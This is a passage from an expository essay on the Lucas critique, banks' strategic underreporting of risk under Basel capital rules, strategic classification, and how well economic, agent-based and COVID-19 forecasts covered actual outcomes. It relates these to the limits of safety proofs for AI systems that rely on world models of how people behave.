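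Rudebusch then fitted the kind of model Lucas had criticized, in which output and inflation depend only on their past values and past interest rates, and tested whether its coefficients had changed. When nothing has changed, such a test still reports a change in about 5% of samples. In the simulations with forward-looking people, it detected a change in 4 to 16% of samples, even though Rudebusch gave it the exact date of the switch. When he made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

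Rudebusch attributes this mainly to small changes in the coefficients rather than to a weak test. The fitted models also responded to shocks in much the same way whichever rule had produced the data. This is a good reason to keep using simple models for policies similar to past ones, but Rudebusch warns against relying on them for rules outside historical experience. The same kind of test has also rejected some models with deep parameters. By Rudebusch's account, one of these is a strongly forward-looking model examined by Estrella and Fuhrer, who later published *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003).

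The result also depends on which policy changes the simulations include. By one estimate, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980. Such a rule made the simulated economy unstable, so Rudebusch raised the figure to 1.1. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, used a model in which a weak response to inflation leaves more than one possible path for the economy. In their simulations, changing the rule altered both the simple model's coefficients and the size of its errors.

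A proof needs a limit on how far the coefficients could move under the new rule, and a test that finds no change doesn't provide one. The test also rarely detected the switch, even with 60 years of quarterly data and a known date, which is discouraging for a monitor. A larger change would show up sooner, but perhaps not soon enough, as the example with 4% inflation illustrates.

### Learning from past surprises

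Economists can estimate what happens after a central bank surprises the public by raising interest rates. An older method uses these estimates to imitate a new policy rule by adding a fresh surprise every quarter, so that the interest rate always ends up where the rule would have put it. But people who keep being surprised in the same direction will start to expect the changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) acknowledges that its own procedure has this limitation, and cites the defense that the public will take a long time to notice the interventions if they are small enough.

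McKay and Wolf avoid the repeated surprises by announcing all the policy changes at the start. For a disturbance that lasts two quarters, economists need to know how the economy responds to an unexpected rate change now and to an announcement now of a change next quarter. They then choose the sizes of the two changes so that interest rates and inflation satisfy the new rule this quarter and people expect them to satisfy it next quarter, which gives two equations with two unknowns. People then expect the same interest rates as under the new rule, so they behave as they would under it.

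McKay and Wolf prove that this gives the right answer under two conditions, even if nobody knows γ, κ or β. The economy must respond linearly, so that a change twice as large has twice the effect, and the policy must affect people only through the interest rates they expect. Many standard models meet both conditions. Lucas's sellers don't meet the second, because policy also changes what they can infer from a price. The method is also a poor fit for the plan to hold unemployment at 3%, because it compares ways of stabilizing the economy around its long-run level. McKay and Wolf consider it less suited to policies that move that level, such as a new inflation target.

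The method also needs a lot of data, because for longer disturbances economists have to know the response to announcements about every future quarter. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, argue that economists can't estimate these responses from the data because there are more kinds of shock than observed variables. *Control VAR* (2025) adds that a surprise may carry news about later policy that would have happened anyway, in which case the estimate mixes the effects of both.

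Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, accept that the available evidence is mostly about short-lived changes in interest rates, and they use models to estimate the effects of longer ones. In two of their three applications, the data gave much the same answer without the models. The third concerns the Federal Reserve's options after inflation rose in 2021. In standard models, the Fed could have lowered inflation by steering expectations about future interest rates, with little or no short-run loss of output. In models whose price setters give less weight to the distant future, this strategy doesn't work. Both kinds of model match the evidence on short-lived changes, so we can't use that evidence to decide which prediction to trust.

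### Deploying an AI system as a change of rule

Machine-learned world models have the same weakness as the old forecasting models. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained neural networks on data from simulated DSGE economies. The networks predicted familiar conditions accurately, but after very large shocks their errors were up to about 40 times as large. Adding simulated data from rare conditions and other policy rules to the training reduced errors under a new rule by a factor of 10 to 280 when that rule took the economy into unfamiliar conditions. However, the extra data came from the same DSGE models that supplied the correct answers in the tests. The experiment therefore shows how much it helps to have the right model of people, which developers lack outside a simulation.

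An AI system's behavior can act as the policy rule. Suppose a company builds a system to screen job applications and trains it on past applications, in which careful writing was a sign of careful work. Once many employers use the system, applicants learn what it rewards and write accordingly, so careful writing becomes a weaker sign of careful work. In Lucas's notation, the system's policy is λ and the applicants' behavior is θ(λ). The critique applies most sharply when an agent's policy enters the process that generates the data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

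Guaranteed safe AI keeps the policy separate from the world model. This works if the world model describes how people will respond to any policy the system might follow, including what they learn about it over months of use. If the world model only describes how people behaved before the system existed, the verifier will still produce a valid proof, but the proof will be about people who haven't yet adapted to the system.

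The comparison with a central bank has limits. A new interest rate rule affects everyone in the economy, while a system with few users gives hardly anyone a reason to change their behavior. Developers can also give a new version to a random sample of employers and compare the results, whereas a country can't try out two monetary policies side by side. But a small trial may miss how applicants would adapt to a widely used system, because few will bother to learn what it rewards if it screens only 1% of applications.

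In another respect, deployment is the harder case. Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a fixed rule that the public understands, but not how they would respond to unannounced changes without a clear pattern. A central bank's rule can be as short as i = φp. Nobody can write down the policy of a large neural network in a form its users could understand, and developers often replace the network before people have adjusted to it. Lucas advised policymakers who want to forecast the public's response to tell the public what rule they will follow. The company with the screening system could publish its criteria and keep them fixed for a few years, which would make applicants' responses easier to study but also make the system easier to game.

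## Bank risk models used as rules

A strategic response is a change of behavior aimed at getting a better result from a known rule, as when applicants tailor their letters to a screening system. The Lucas critique applies even if nobody has such an aim, but banks often do. Many large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold. A lower estimate means less capital, so a bank can gain a lot by underestimating its risk.

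A bank's capital is the money its owners have put into the business or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on minimum standards, which its members write into national law. Under its first agreement, in 1988, most company loans carried a risk weight of 100%, and banks had to hold capital worth 8% of the risk-weighted amount. Such a loan of €10 million therefore required €800,000 of capital, whether the borrower was solid or nearly bankrupt. This made risky loans, which pay more interest, relatively attractive.

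Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks either keep fixed weights (the standard approach) or put their own estimates into a formula written by the Committee (the internal ratings-based approach). In the simpler version of the internal approach, a bank estimates only the probability that the borrower defaults within a year (PD). In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that amount the bank would lose (LGD).

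### One loan, two estimates

The formula appears in the rulebook of the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. In simplified notation, it is

capital = loan × LGD × (PD* − PD) × m

PD* is the default rate among similar borrowers in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The formula calculates it from PD on the assumption that all borrowers depend partly on the same economy. Subtracting PD removes the losses of an average year, which the BIS rules treat separately. The factor m adjusts for the length of the loan.

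For a €10 million loan to a large company, with 2.5 years to run and an LGD of 45%, a bank that estimates PD at 1% gets a PD* of 14.0% and an m of 1.26, and needs about €739,000 of capital. If it estimates PD at 0.5% instead, PD* falls to 9.8%, m rises to 1.33 and the requirement drops by about a quarter, to about €557,000. The requirement is less sensitive to PD for riskier borrowers, so lowering an estimate from 3% to 2.5% reduces it by only about 5%.

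The formula amounts to a probabilistic safety guarantee that losses will exceed the bank's reserves in at most one year out of a thousand. A verifier given the reported probability of default (PD) would confirm this every time, even if the reported PD were wrong. But if a bank with a large pool of such loans reports a PD of 0.5% when the true PD is 1%, the same formula with the true PD puts the chance of losses exceeding those reserves at about one in 250 a year, ignoring the maturity adjustment.

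### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) compared banks' estimates with what later happened to the loans, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 chose the internal approach, but they made about half of the loans. These banks moved to the new rules one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. For several years, the same bank therefore reported a probability of default (PD) for two groups of loans, but only one group's PDs were used to set its capital requirements.

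| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | PD determines capital | PD has no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The default estimates that determined capital were about 0.8 percentage points too low on average, while the others had no significant error. The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and his coauthors also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the same year, which doesn't depend on collateral. The estimates were still lower where they determined capital, by 22 to 45% across the various comparisons.

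The banks seem to have known that they were understating the risk. They charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, even when the borrower was the same company in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the rest. The register contains no interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to calculate them from companies' accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. A bank with little competition can also charge more for reasons unrelated to risk.

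Their best answer to that objection compares low-risk and high-risk borrowers. If banks shade their estimates to save capital, they should do it mostly for low-risk borrowers, where the curve is steepest and a small cut in the estimate saves the most. For companies with below-median PDs, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger under the new rules, while for the others there was no significant difference. Market power would not obviously produce this pattern. The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), adds that banks with more to gain underreported more.

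Actual loan losses were about 0.5% in both groups, so the main change was that banks held less capital against similar losses. Differences between banks' risk weights do not always indicate manipulation. In 2013, the Basel Committee compared large banks around the world and attributed up to three quarters of the variation in their credit risk weights to real differences in their assets.

### Trading desks

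Banks also use models to set capital for trading. The usual measure has long been value at risk, the loss that a desk should exceed on only one day in 100. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days when losses exceeded the reported figure. Such days became more frequent in the quarter after a bank's equity fell. The effect was especially strong when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need an accurate figure.

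The rules of the time did include a monitor that compared losses with the reported figure. The capital requirement was roughly three times that figure, and the multiplier rose in steps as losses exceeded it more often, reaching four at ten or more of the last 250 trading days. But the penalty was too small to deter a large lie. Suppose a desk's true value at risk is €10 million and it reports €5 million. If its results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 30 days a year, and it will get the highest multiplier. Its requirement is then about €20 million, a third less than the €30 million for an honest desk. The deterrent is the risk that the supervisor withdraws the bank's permission to use the model.

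Other banks have overstated their risk. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks. Losses should have exceeded the reported value-at-risk on about 74 of those days but did so on only two. The banks may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a breach, or they may have added up the risks of different desks without allowing for diversification. Because banks err in both directions, a regulator can't correct their reports by multiplying them all by the same factor.

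### Goodhart's law and endogenous risk

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, said that any observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is often quoted in a later, stronger wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart described a tendency for a previously observed relation between two things, such as estimated and actual defaults, to collapse once people use one to control the other.

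In the German data, interest rates kept their relation to risk better than the PD estimates did, and they had no effect on capital requirements. If regulators based capital requirements on interest rates instead, then by Goodhart's law that relation would probably weaken too, for instance because banks would charge lower interest and higher fees.

A risk model can fail even when every bank reports honestly. Jón Daníelsson argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002) that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it, because it treats market risk as independent of what banks do, although their trades help create it. Economists call risk that arises this way endogenous risk.

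Suppose a bank limits its value at risk to €10 million. If prices typically move by 1% a day, the limit allows it to hold about €429 million of shares. If daily moves grow to 1.5%, it can hold only €286 million and has to sell €143 million. One bank can do this without much effect on prices. If 30 banks use the same model and limit, they try to sell €4.3 billion at once, prices fall further, measured risk rises again, and the limits force another round of sales. This danger won't appear in past data if fewer banks followed such limits when the data were collected.

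Daníelsson and Hyun Song Shin compared this to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway sideways when it opened in 2000. Walkers adjusted their steps to the movement, which brought them into step with each other and made the bridge sway more. An engineer who treats the steps as independent will calculate that so many people almost never push the same way at once. Similarly, a sound model of one bank's trading risk would need an upper bound on how much other institutions might sell in response to the same signal, but the bank can't see their positions. It is hard to establish how much selling driven by risk models contributed to any particular crash, because frightened investors without a risk model also sell.

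### Strategic classification

Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the problem of people gaming a known rule into a game with two moves. The designer first publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people according to their features, such as their income or number of credit cards. Each person, with true features x, then chooses the features y to present, so as to maximize

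f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is the value of the decision to that person and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. The designer wants the decisions to match what people deserve on their true features, and picks f knowing how they will respond.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true credit score is at least 600. A loan is worth €1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs €20 to fake. Nobody will fake more than 50 points, so the lender publishes a cutoff of 650. Applicants with a true score of 600 or more can reach it without spending more than the loan is worth, and those below 600 can't. The lender makes the right decision every time, but applicants with true scores between 600 and 650 have to pay for a higher score to get a loan they already qualify for.

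This result depends on faking a point costing €20. If it costs only €10, applicants with a true score of 550 get through. If it costs €40, the lender turns away good applicants between 600 and 625. If some people pay €10 and others €40, no single cutoff is right for both. Hardt and his coauthors proved that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the cost depends on the difference between a score for the new features and a score for the old ones. With arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable.

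To guarantee only that nobody below 600 gets a loan, the lender needs less information: the most anyone could gain by faking and the least anyone could pay per point. If people don't spend more on faking than they gain, these two numbers give a behavior bound, a limit on how far a score can move. But the lower limit on costs has to cover methods that nobody has tried yet, and it will be wrong if someone starts selling a cheaper one.

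A bank can estimate its gain from misreporting fairly easily. If capital costs 8 percentage points a year more than other funding, cutting the reported PD in the €10 million example saves about €15,000 a year. The gain is much larger for a bank that is close to its minimum and would otherwise have to raise new capital or stop lending, which fits the finding about trading desks with falling equity. The expected cost is mainly the chance of getting caught times the penalty, and no regulator can prove a lower limit on that cost. Auction designers try to avoid the problem with rules under which bidders gain nothing by misreporting.

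### The output floor

The Basel Committee responded in December 2017 by limiting how much a bank can gain from its models. Risk-weighted assets are the amounts a bank has lent or invested, multiplied by their risk weights. Under the output floor, they must equal

the larger of (model result) and 0.725 × (standard result)

If a bank had only loans like the one above, each with a standard weight of 100%, the model would give a weight of 69.6% at a PD of 0.5%. The floor raises this to 72.5%, which increases the capital for each loan from €557,000 to €580,000. At a PD of 1%, the floor has no effect. The Committee also restricted the inputs, and under the BIS rules a bank may not use a PD below 0.05%, except for exposures to governments.

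The floor is an any-behavior guarantee, because no estimate can bring the total more than 27.5% below the result from the standard approaches. It doesn't guarantee that a bank has enough capital. The standard weights are coarse, so a bank can still choose the riskier of two loans with the same weight, which is the problem internal models were meant to solve. The floor applies to the bank's total, so high estimates in one portfolio can offset low ones in another.

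In the European Union, the output floor started at 50% in January 2025 and is 55% in 2026. It will reach 72.5% in 2030, though some temporary concessions, including one for companies without a credit rating, run until the end of 2032. The Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, has scheduled its floor to start at 60% on January 1, 2027, and rise to 72.5% in 2030.

The largest American banks already face a stricter rule. They calculate their capital ratios both with models and with standard weights, and the lower ratio has to meet the requirement, so using models can't lower the amount of capital they need. In March 2026, the US agencies proposed replacing the two calculations with a single standardized one, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote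 that month (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The Fed meets to vote on December 10 (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

The proposal ends the use of internal models for credit risk but keeps them for trading risk, with no output floor, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Trading is excepted because it produces frequent data. A supervisor can check a trading model about 250 times a year, but a one-year default estimate only once. However, Begley and his coauthors found that banks underreported risk in trading models despite those daily checks, and without a floor, nothing in the formula limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by underreporting.

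## The record of economic and agent-based forecasts

A bank supervisor can check a value-at-risk figure by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. A similar count works for forecasts of economies and epidemics if the forecaster states a range. If an economist publishes 95% intervals for economic growth, about 95 outcomes in 100 should fall inside them. The share that does is called the coverage. If the coverage is only 70%, about 30 outcomes in 100 fall outside the intervals, instead of the expected 5.

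A safety proof depends more on a forecast's coverage, or how often outcomes fall inside its interval, than on the accuracy of the central forecast. Suppose an AI system allocates beds for a group of hospitals, and a verifier has proved that every patient will get a bed as long as weekly admissions stay inside a 95% interval. If misses are independent, the chance that admissions stay inside the interval throughout a ten-week wave is about 60%. If the coverage is actually 70%, the chance is about 3%.

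A uselessly wide interval can have high coverage, since a range from zero to the whole population always contains the true value. An average can also hide when the failures happen. If coverage is 98% in 90 quiet weeks and 50% in the ten weeks of a wave, the average is 93%, which looks almost right even though the interval fails in half the weeks of the wave, when hospitals need it.

### Recessions

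An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. They then checked the average private forecast at four dates.

| Date of forecast | Recessions missed (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average error in recession years, in percentage points |
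|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | −5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | −4.8 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | −2.0 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | −0.4 |

In April of the year before each recession, forecasters predicted only five of the 153 recessions. In October of the recession year, they still expected growth in 35 cases. The International Monetary Fund did about as well, missing 147 recessions at the first date and 40 at the second. Between the first April and the following October, forecasters did lower their forecasts for 134 of the 153 recession years, but not by nearly enough.

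Self-defeating forecasts, which lead a government to prevent the predicted recession, can't explain much of this record. They would appear as false alarms, and forecasts made in April of the year before included only eight of those.

These figures concern central forecasts, so an error doesn't always mean that an interval failed. A forecaster who expects 3% growth and gives a range from −3% to 9% has allowed for a recession. But the errors show how wide the range has to be. An interval that left out every recession could cover at most 88% of the years in this sample. To include the average recession, an interval published in April of the year before would have to reach almost 6 percentage points below the central forecast, and more than 7 in emerging economies. A finance ministry using such an interval to prove its budget safe would have to plan for a slump every year.

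An and colleagues discuss two explanations for the misses. Forecasters may lack the information, or they may lack the incentive, because wrongly predicting a recession can hurt their reputation more than correctly predicting one helps it. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. Forecasters also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues take this as some support for the first explanation, since economic models seem to be poor at predicting any large departure from normal growth.

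### Inflation under a steady central bank

Central banks adopted DSGE models, which are built on households and firms that plan ahead, partly because their forecasts compared well with statistical and official ones. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) found that a standard DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly in absolute terms, and that statistical models and expert judgment did equally poorly. Other researchers had already found that macroeconomic forecasts compared badly with naive ones, such as assuming no change, during the Great Moderation, the calm period that began in the mid-1980s.

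A good defense of the models is that effective monetary policy makes inflation hard to forecast. A central bank that offsets every foreseeable rise in inflation leaves only the unforeseeable ones, just as a thermostat that corrects every change it can detect leaves only small, nearly random deviations in temperature. Edge and Gürkaynak point out that their own model implies inflation deviations should be unpredictable under strong monetary policy. A wrong model may imply this too, so they conclude that forecasts from those years are a poor test of any model.

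A safety proof needs only a limit on the size of the small deviations, not a prediction of each one. A limit such as "inflation stays within one point of 2%" would have held for many years in many rich countries. But like the fitted Phillips curve, it can fail once the central bank changes policy or loses the public's trust.

In August 2021, the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 4% around the end of the year. It reached 11.1% in October 2022. According to Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, the Bank seriously underestimated the effect of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Bank also thought at first that the rise in inflation was temporary, probably because it relied too heavily on "anchored expectations", the idea that businesses and households would keep expecting low inflation. Inflation was already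 5.5% in January 2022, the month before the invasion, so the war doesn't account for the whole error.

The Bank of England commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that other central banks and forecasters had made errors similar to the Bank's. The Bank had long published its forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands around the central forecast show how likely different outcomes are. The review recommended dropping these charts and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. A scenario may be more informative than a band, but it has no probability attached, so a verifier could use it to prove what happens if energy prices double but not to bound the chance that they will.

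### An agent-based model of Austria

In an agent-based model, programmers write rules for individual people and firms, simulate their interactions, and add up the results. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of Austria with an agent for each of its about 8.9 million people and more than half a million firms. The model also includes agents for public bodies and foreign customers, a bank, and a central bank.

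Each quarter begins with expectations. All firms and households forecast output and inflation with the same simple formula,

expected next value = α · current value + β

and they re-estimate α and β every quarter from the data so far. (For output, the formula uses logarithms.) A firm uses these forecasts to decide how much to produce and what price to charge. A household uses them to estimate its income, and spends a fixed share of it.

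The program then works through the quarter in a set order. It draws random shocks, for example to exports. Firms apply for loans, and the bank lends only if its own capital and the borrower's debt stay within set limits. Firms hire workers, produce and sell. Buyers choose firms at random, but are more likely to choose large firms and those with low prices. They may go without if the firms they visit have sold out. At the end of the quarter, the program updates everyone's accounts.

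A firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt. Its workers lose their wages and spend less, the bank writes off the loan and may have to lend less to others, and more firms may fail in later quarters. This chain of events emerges from the rules, without the programmers having written an equation for it.

Poledna and colleagues had to set the simulation's parameters before it could forecast, a step called calibration. They took most of the values directly from official statistics. The census gives the number of people outside the labor force, and tables of trade between industries show how much material each industry needs per unit of output. The income tax rate is total income tax divided by total income. By law, unemployment benefits are 55% of net pay, which comes to 36% of gross pay at the model's tax rates.

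Critics of agent-based models object that they have so many parameters that they can reproduce almost any pattern in past data. Setting the values in advance from official statistics leaves little room for such tuning, but national totals don't show how individuals react. Every household in the model pays income tax at the same average rate of 21% and spends the same share of its income, whether it is rich, poor or worried about losing a job. These shares come from years with particular policies, so the Lucas critique applies to them too.

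For each forecast, the researchers set the model to the state of the economy in a given quarter, ran it 500 times with different random draws, and averaged the results. They did this for 39 starting quarters from 2010 to 2019 and compared the forecasts with those of standard models.

The simplest of these models was an autoregression, which predicts a quantity only from its previous value and does not represent people. Its typical error for GDP was about 0.5% one quarter ahead and 2.9% three years ahead. The agent-based model's error was 1.7% smaller than the autoregression's at one quarter and 2.7% larger at three years, but neither difference was statistically significant. A DSGE model of Austria did about as well on GDP but far worse on interest rates.

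The agent-based model looked better against a vector autoregression, which predicts each quantity from the previous values of several. Its error in forecasting GDP three years ahead was 49% smaller. Even this gap was not statistically significant, because the 39 forecasts overlap heavily and the test period contains only about three separate three-year stretches.

The model matched the benchmarks, which Poledna and colleagues say no earlier agent-based model had done for a national economy. That is an achievement for such a detailed simulation. The detail lets researchers study how a lockdown would affect restaurants, for example, but it doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for individual sectors. For real estate, the model's error after three years was 3.7 times that of the vector autoregression, partly because official statistics estimate the rent that homeowners would pay to themselves.

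The test was easier than real forecasting. The researchers used revised data, which forecasters don't have at the time, and the Austrian tables of trade between industries appear four to five years late. The test period also began after the worst of the financial crisis and ended before the pandemic.

Little of this record concerns coverage. Poledna and colleagues plot a 90% interval for Austria's quarterly growth from 2011 to 2013. It contains 10 of the 12 quarters, or 83%, but 12 quarters are too few to distinguish 83% coverage from 90%. The researchers also gave the model the actual exports, imports and government spending for those years, which a forecaster in 2010 would not have known. Exports alone equal about half of Austria's GDP, so that forecaster would have needed a much wider interval.

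Repeated runs give a statistical guarantee about the model's behavior. If none of 500 independent runs contains a 10% fall in GDP, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the model produces such a fall in at most about 0.6% of runs. More runs without such a fall would lower this figure, but they wouldn't reduce the risk that real households cut their spending in a way the model's rules don't allow.

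*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends this approach by adding housing markets, among other features. Hommes and Poledna, in *Forecasting economic crises*, apply an agent-based model of the euro area to the 2008 crisis, the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic. They argue that such models suit crises better than DSGE models. Economists usually solve a DSGE model by approximating it near its normal state, which suppresses the feedback loops that cause crises, whereas a simulation can keep them. This is a good reason to use agent-based models to explore how a crisis might spread, but the feedback also makes the results more sensitive to behavioral rules that nobody has measured in a crisis.

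### Imperial College's no-action scenario

Epidemic models can also simulate individuals, who infect each other at home, at school and at work. The best-known example is the simulation behind *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), a report Imperial College London published on March 16, 2020. The report estimated that an epidemic without any countermeasures would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

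*Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* describes how the researchers adapted a simulation of influenza and filled gaps in the data with assumptions. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average and that 0.9% of infected people would die. In the simulation, 81% of the population caught the virus. At these rates, a population of 65 million would have about 470,000 deaths, close to the report's figure for Great Britain.

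The scenario also assumed that people would go on meeting each other as usual while hundreds of thousands died, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. In a second scenario, people with symptoms stayed at home, their households went into quarantine and those over 70 reduced their contacts. Projected deaths fell to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. The researchers had to assume how many people would comply, for example 70% of those with symptoms and 50% of affected households.

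The forecast of 510,000 deaths assumed that neither the public nor the government would respond to the epidemic. But many people were already avoiding contact, and Britain went into lockdown a week after the report appeared, so the much lower death toll that spring neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Later studies could test some of its assumptions, such as how often infections were fatal and how fast the virus spread, but they could not measure what people in Britain would have done without a lockdown.

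Judging the policy requires an estimate of how many people would have died without it. *The coronavirus response* criticizes the assumptions behind comparisons of scenarios with and without interventions. Taken at face value, the two scenarios imply that the measures would save 260,000 lives in Great Britain. If people had become careful on their own and only 350,000 had died without the measures, the same measures would have saved 100,000.

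The no-action scenario works better as an upper limit than as a forecast. This use needs only a modest assumption about behavior, that people won't mix more during an epidemic than before it. A health service could use such a limit to prove that a given stock of supplies is large enough, provided the biological assumptions are also pessimistic enough. However, the limit may be several times too high, and it can't show which of two policies is better.

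### Coverage in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Forecasts for the next few weeks are much easier to check. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research teams submitted weekly forecasts with prediction intervals, and the Hub combined them into one forecast.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Depending on the model, the 95% intervals contained 31% to 93% of the observed values, averaged over the 50 states and over forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The combined forecast's intervals contained 90%.

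One of the 28 models was a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as the previous week and based its interval on the size of past weekly changes. Its intervals contained the actual number of deaths 88% of the time, more often than those of 24 of the other 27 models. The baseline's intervals were wide, and the joint forecast did 39% better on a score that also penalizes width, but most teams' intervals were too narrow for the confidence level they stated.

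For most models that forecast deaths, coverage (the share of outcomes that fell within the prediction intervals) hardly changed between one and four weeks ahead. Errors grew by about 76%, but the intervals widened too. A few teams forecast as far as 20 weeks ahead. Coverage at those longer horizons held steady or declined, and it declined largely because the models underestimated the chance of a new rise.

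The forecasts were much worse in some periods than on average. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at places where deaths were changing quickly. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the joint forecast's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling.

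Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million case forecasts. Coverage, the share of actual counts that fell within the forecast intervals, was lower at four weeks than at one, and it fell below 50% as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the joint forecast for the following week had less than 50% coverage across the states. One team's intervals covered at least 90% of actual counts at the national, state and county levels, but that team stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta.

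A small change in behavior can make a large difference to weekly cases within four weeks. If a state has 10,000 cases a week and the number grows by 30% a week, it will have about 28,600 a week after four weeks. If people instead see the news after the first week and cut their contacts enough to make cases fall by 10% a week, it will have about 9,500. A forecast interval that covers both outcomes has to span a factor of three, even if the forecaster knows everything about the virus.

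Forecasts of deaths are less exposed to this problem because deaths lag behind infections. Most of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, so what the public does tomorrow hardly affects the total. Forecasters could also use recent case numbers to predict deaths, but they had no equally reliable early indicator for cases.

Only seven of the 28 death models and three of the 26 case models assumed that social distancing or similar behavior would change during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues also mention that a forecast may itself influence what people do. However, the drop in coverage during the waves doesn't measure the effect of behavior alone, because new variants, school terms and changes in testing affected the same weeks, and neither evaluation separates these causes.

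Forecasts outside the United States had similar problems. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that forecast intervals were generally too narrow in the autumn of 2020, and that the models beat a simple baseline for cases only at short horizons. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the joint forecasts had trouble predicting when turning points would occur and tended to predict peaks that were too high, although the actual peaks still fell within the four-week intervals in the examples it shows.

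### Projections with stated conditions

Many modelers would object that it is unfair to judge a projection as a forecast. A forecast describes what will happen, while a conditional projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions, such as 80% of people getting vaccinated. If only 60% do, an error in the projected number of cases doesn't show that the model was bad.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project of the Forecast Hub, published 14 rounds of projections that ran for three months to a year. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertain factor with two about another. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked which scenarios had stayed close to reality, and then how well the models did in those weeks.

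The scenarios stayed close to actual conditions for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them obsolete. In the weeks when a scenario still fit, the joint projection's 95% intervals covered 79% of the outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, while the typical single model's intervals covered only about 40%. The joint projection's coverage is respectable for projections months ahead, and it was far more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Still, its intervals missed the outcome about four times as often as they should have, even when the assumptions were roughly right.

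The projections were weakest at predicting increases, correctly identifying 24% of them and showing decreases for another 23%. Howerton and colleagues attribute the poor results for the Delta wave partly to people changing their behavior when cases fell in early summer. The projections did unusually well in the first Omicron wave, when data from South Africa were available and behavior was relatively stable.

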